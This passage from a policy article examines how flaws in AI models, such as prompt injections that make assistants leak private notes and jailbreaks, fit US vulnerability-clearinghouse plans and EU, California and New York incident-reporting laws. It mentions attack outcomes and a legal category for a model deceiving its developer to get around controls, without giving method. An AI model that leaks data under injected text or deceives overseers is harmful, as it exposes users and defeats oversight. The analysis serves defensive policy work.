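The legal definition is also broad. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that American law defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. A model is software, and text that makes an assistant send private notes to a stranger defeats the control meant to keep them private. A jailbreak that produces only a fraudulent letter fits less clearly, because security controls in this law protect computer systems and the information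 on them. CERT/CC has published notes on jailbreaks anyway.

So the definition seems to cover at least some flaws in models, but there is no public example of Gold Eagle handling one. Its methods would also need to change, because officials can't distribute a patch for the leaked notes if nobody has written one. They could still tell hospitals to disconnect the affected assistants from patients' files. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks the government has a really important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

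Gold Eagle might make it harder to get a model flaw handled, because the same analysts may also have to deal with many ordinary bugs. Katie Moussouris, a longtime expert on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Reports could then wait weeks or months. For example, if a team can review 100 reports a week and receives 150, it will have 500 waiting after ten weeks, and a new report will wait five weeks. Reports about models could wait longer if the reviewers start with the easy ones.

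Carnegie Mellon plans to use automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports before they reach CERT/CC's staff. This should work well for bugs that a computer can reproduce, but it may work less well for a flaw that appears in 30 of 100 trials, unless the software runs the trials.

Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would be a "juicy target" for hackers. That risk is greater for flaws in models, because a stolen report about an ordinary bug loses most of its value once people install the patch, while a stolen prompt injection might work for years. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, doubts that the clearinghouse is needed and would prefer the government to restaff CISA. He argues that the private sector is already doing a great job. His argument is more convincing for ordinary software than for flaws that transfer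 between models, because companies and open-source groups have recently started several projects to coordinate work on ordinary software.

Developers don't have to tell Gold Eagle anything. The clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats. National Law Review noted in July that Congress had authorised the main protections only until 30 September 2026. Lawyers have a good reason to advise companies against sharing when those protections are about to expire.

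### What must a developer report by law?

None of the main AI and product-security laws in Europe, California and New York requires a developer to tell its competitors about a flaw. Most of the reporting duties are to governments, and begin only after someone has been harmed or an attacker has used the flaw.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline for the first report | Does it cover an unexploited flaw in a model? |
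|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national regulators | Normally 15 days, sooner for the worst cases | No |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours | Not yet; from December 2027, sometimes |
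| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Hardly ever |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents, to a state office | 72 hours | Hardly ever |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A researcher who makes an assistant leak invented medical notes hasn't caused any of these harms. If a criminal used the same flaw to steal real medical notes, the developer might have to report a breach of fundamental rights, and European privacy law could separately require a report within 72 hours.

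The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, so the duty for those systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duty for the most powerful models already applies. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. They might mention a known flaw in that report, but it would inform the regulator, not other developers.

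The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to ordinary vulnerability reporting. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting it. They must also inform affected users. The Act covers online services that a product needs in order to work, so it probably applies to an installed coding agent and the company's servers behind it, but probably not to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

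A company needs to report exploitation under the Act only if it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw without permission. EchoLeak wouldn't have qualified if Microsoft is right that no customers were affected, and a researcher's tests on her own accounts wouldn't qualify either. This gives companies an incentive not to watch for prompt injection, since watching for it will give them more evidence to report.

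From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require a company that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains that component, whether or not anyone has exploited it. If a model counts as a component, the maker of an email assistant would have to tell the model's developer about the leaked notes. That would help, but the developer wouldn't have to warn the other companies that use its model or the developers of similar models. It is also unclear whether a model that runs on the developer's own servers counts as a component of another company's product.

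California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most powerful models. Most of the critical safety incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to report this even if nobody was hurt. But this exception covers what a model does by itself, so the law wouldn't cover a jailbreak that an outsider found and nobody used.

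New York's law largely follows California's definitions, though developers get less time to report incidents. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader than the amended law. It covered critical failures of technical controls that clearly increased the risk of very serious harm. A jailbreak that reliably unlocked help with biological weapons might have counted, even before anyone used it.

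Requiring developers to report every unexploited flaw would be a mistake, because all current language models have jailbreaks and the regulator would receive more reports than it could read. It might work better to require a report only when a developer learns of a serious flaw that probably affects other companies' models. The developer would tell a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which would then warn the other companies without saying where the report came from. The finder could still report to just one company, and that company wouldn't have to contact its rivals. But the rule would depend on the developer's judgement of which flaws affect other models, and CERT/CC would need more analysts.
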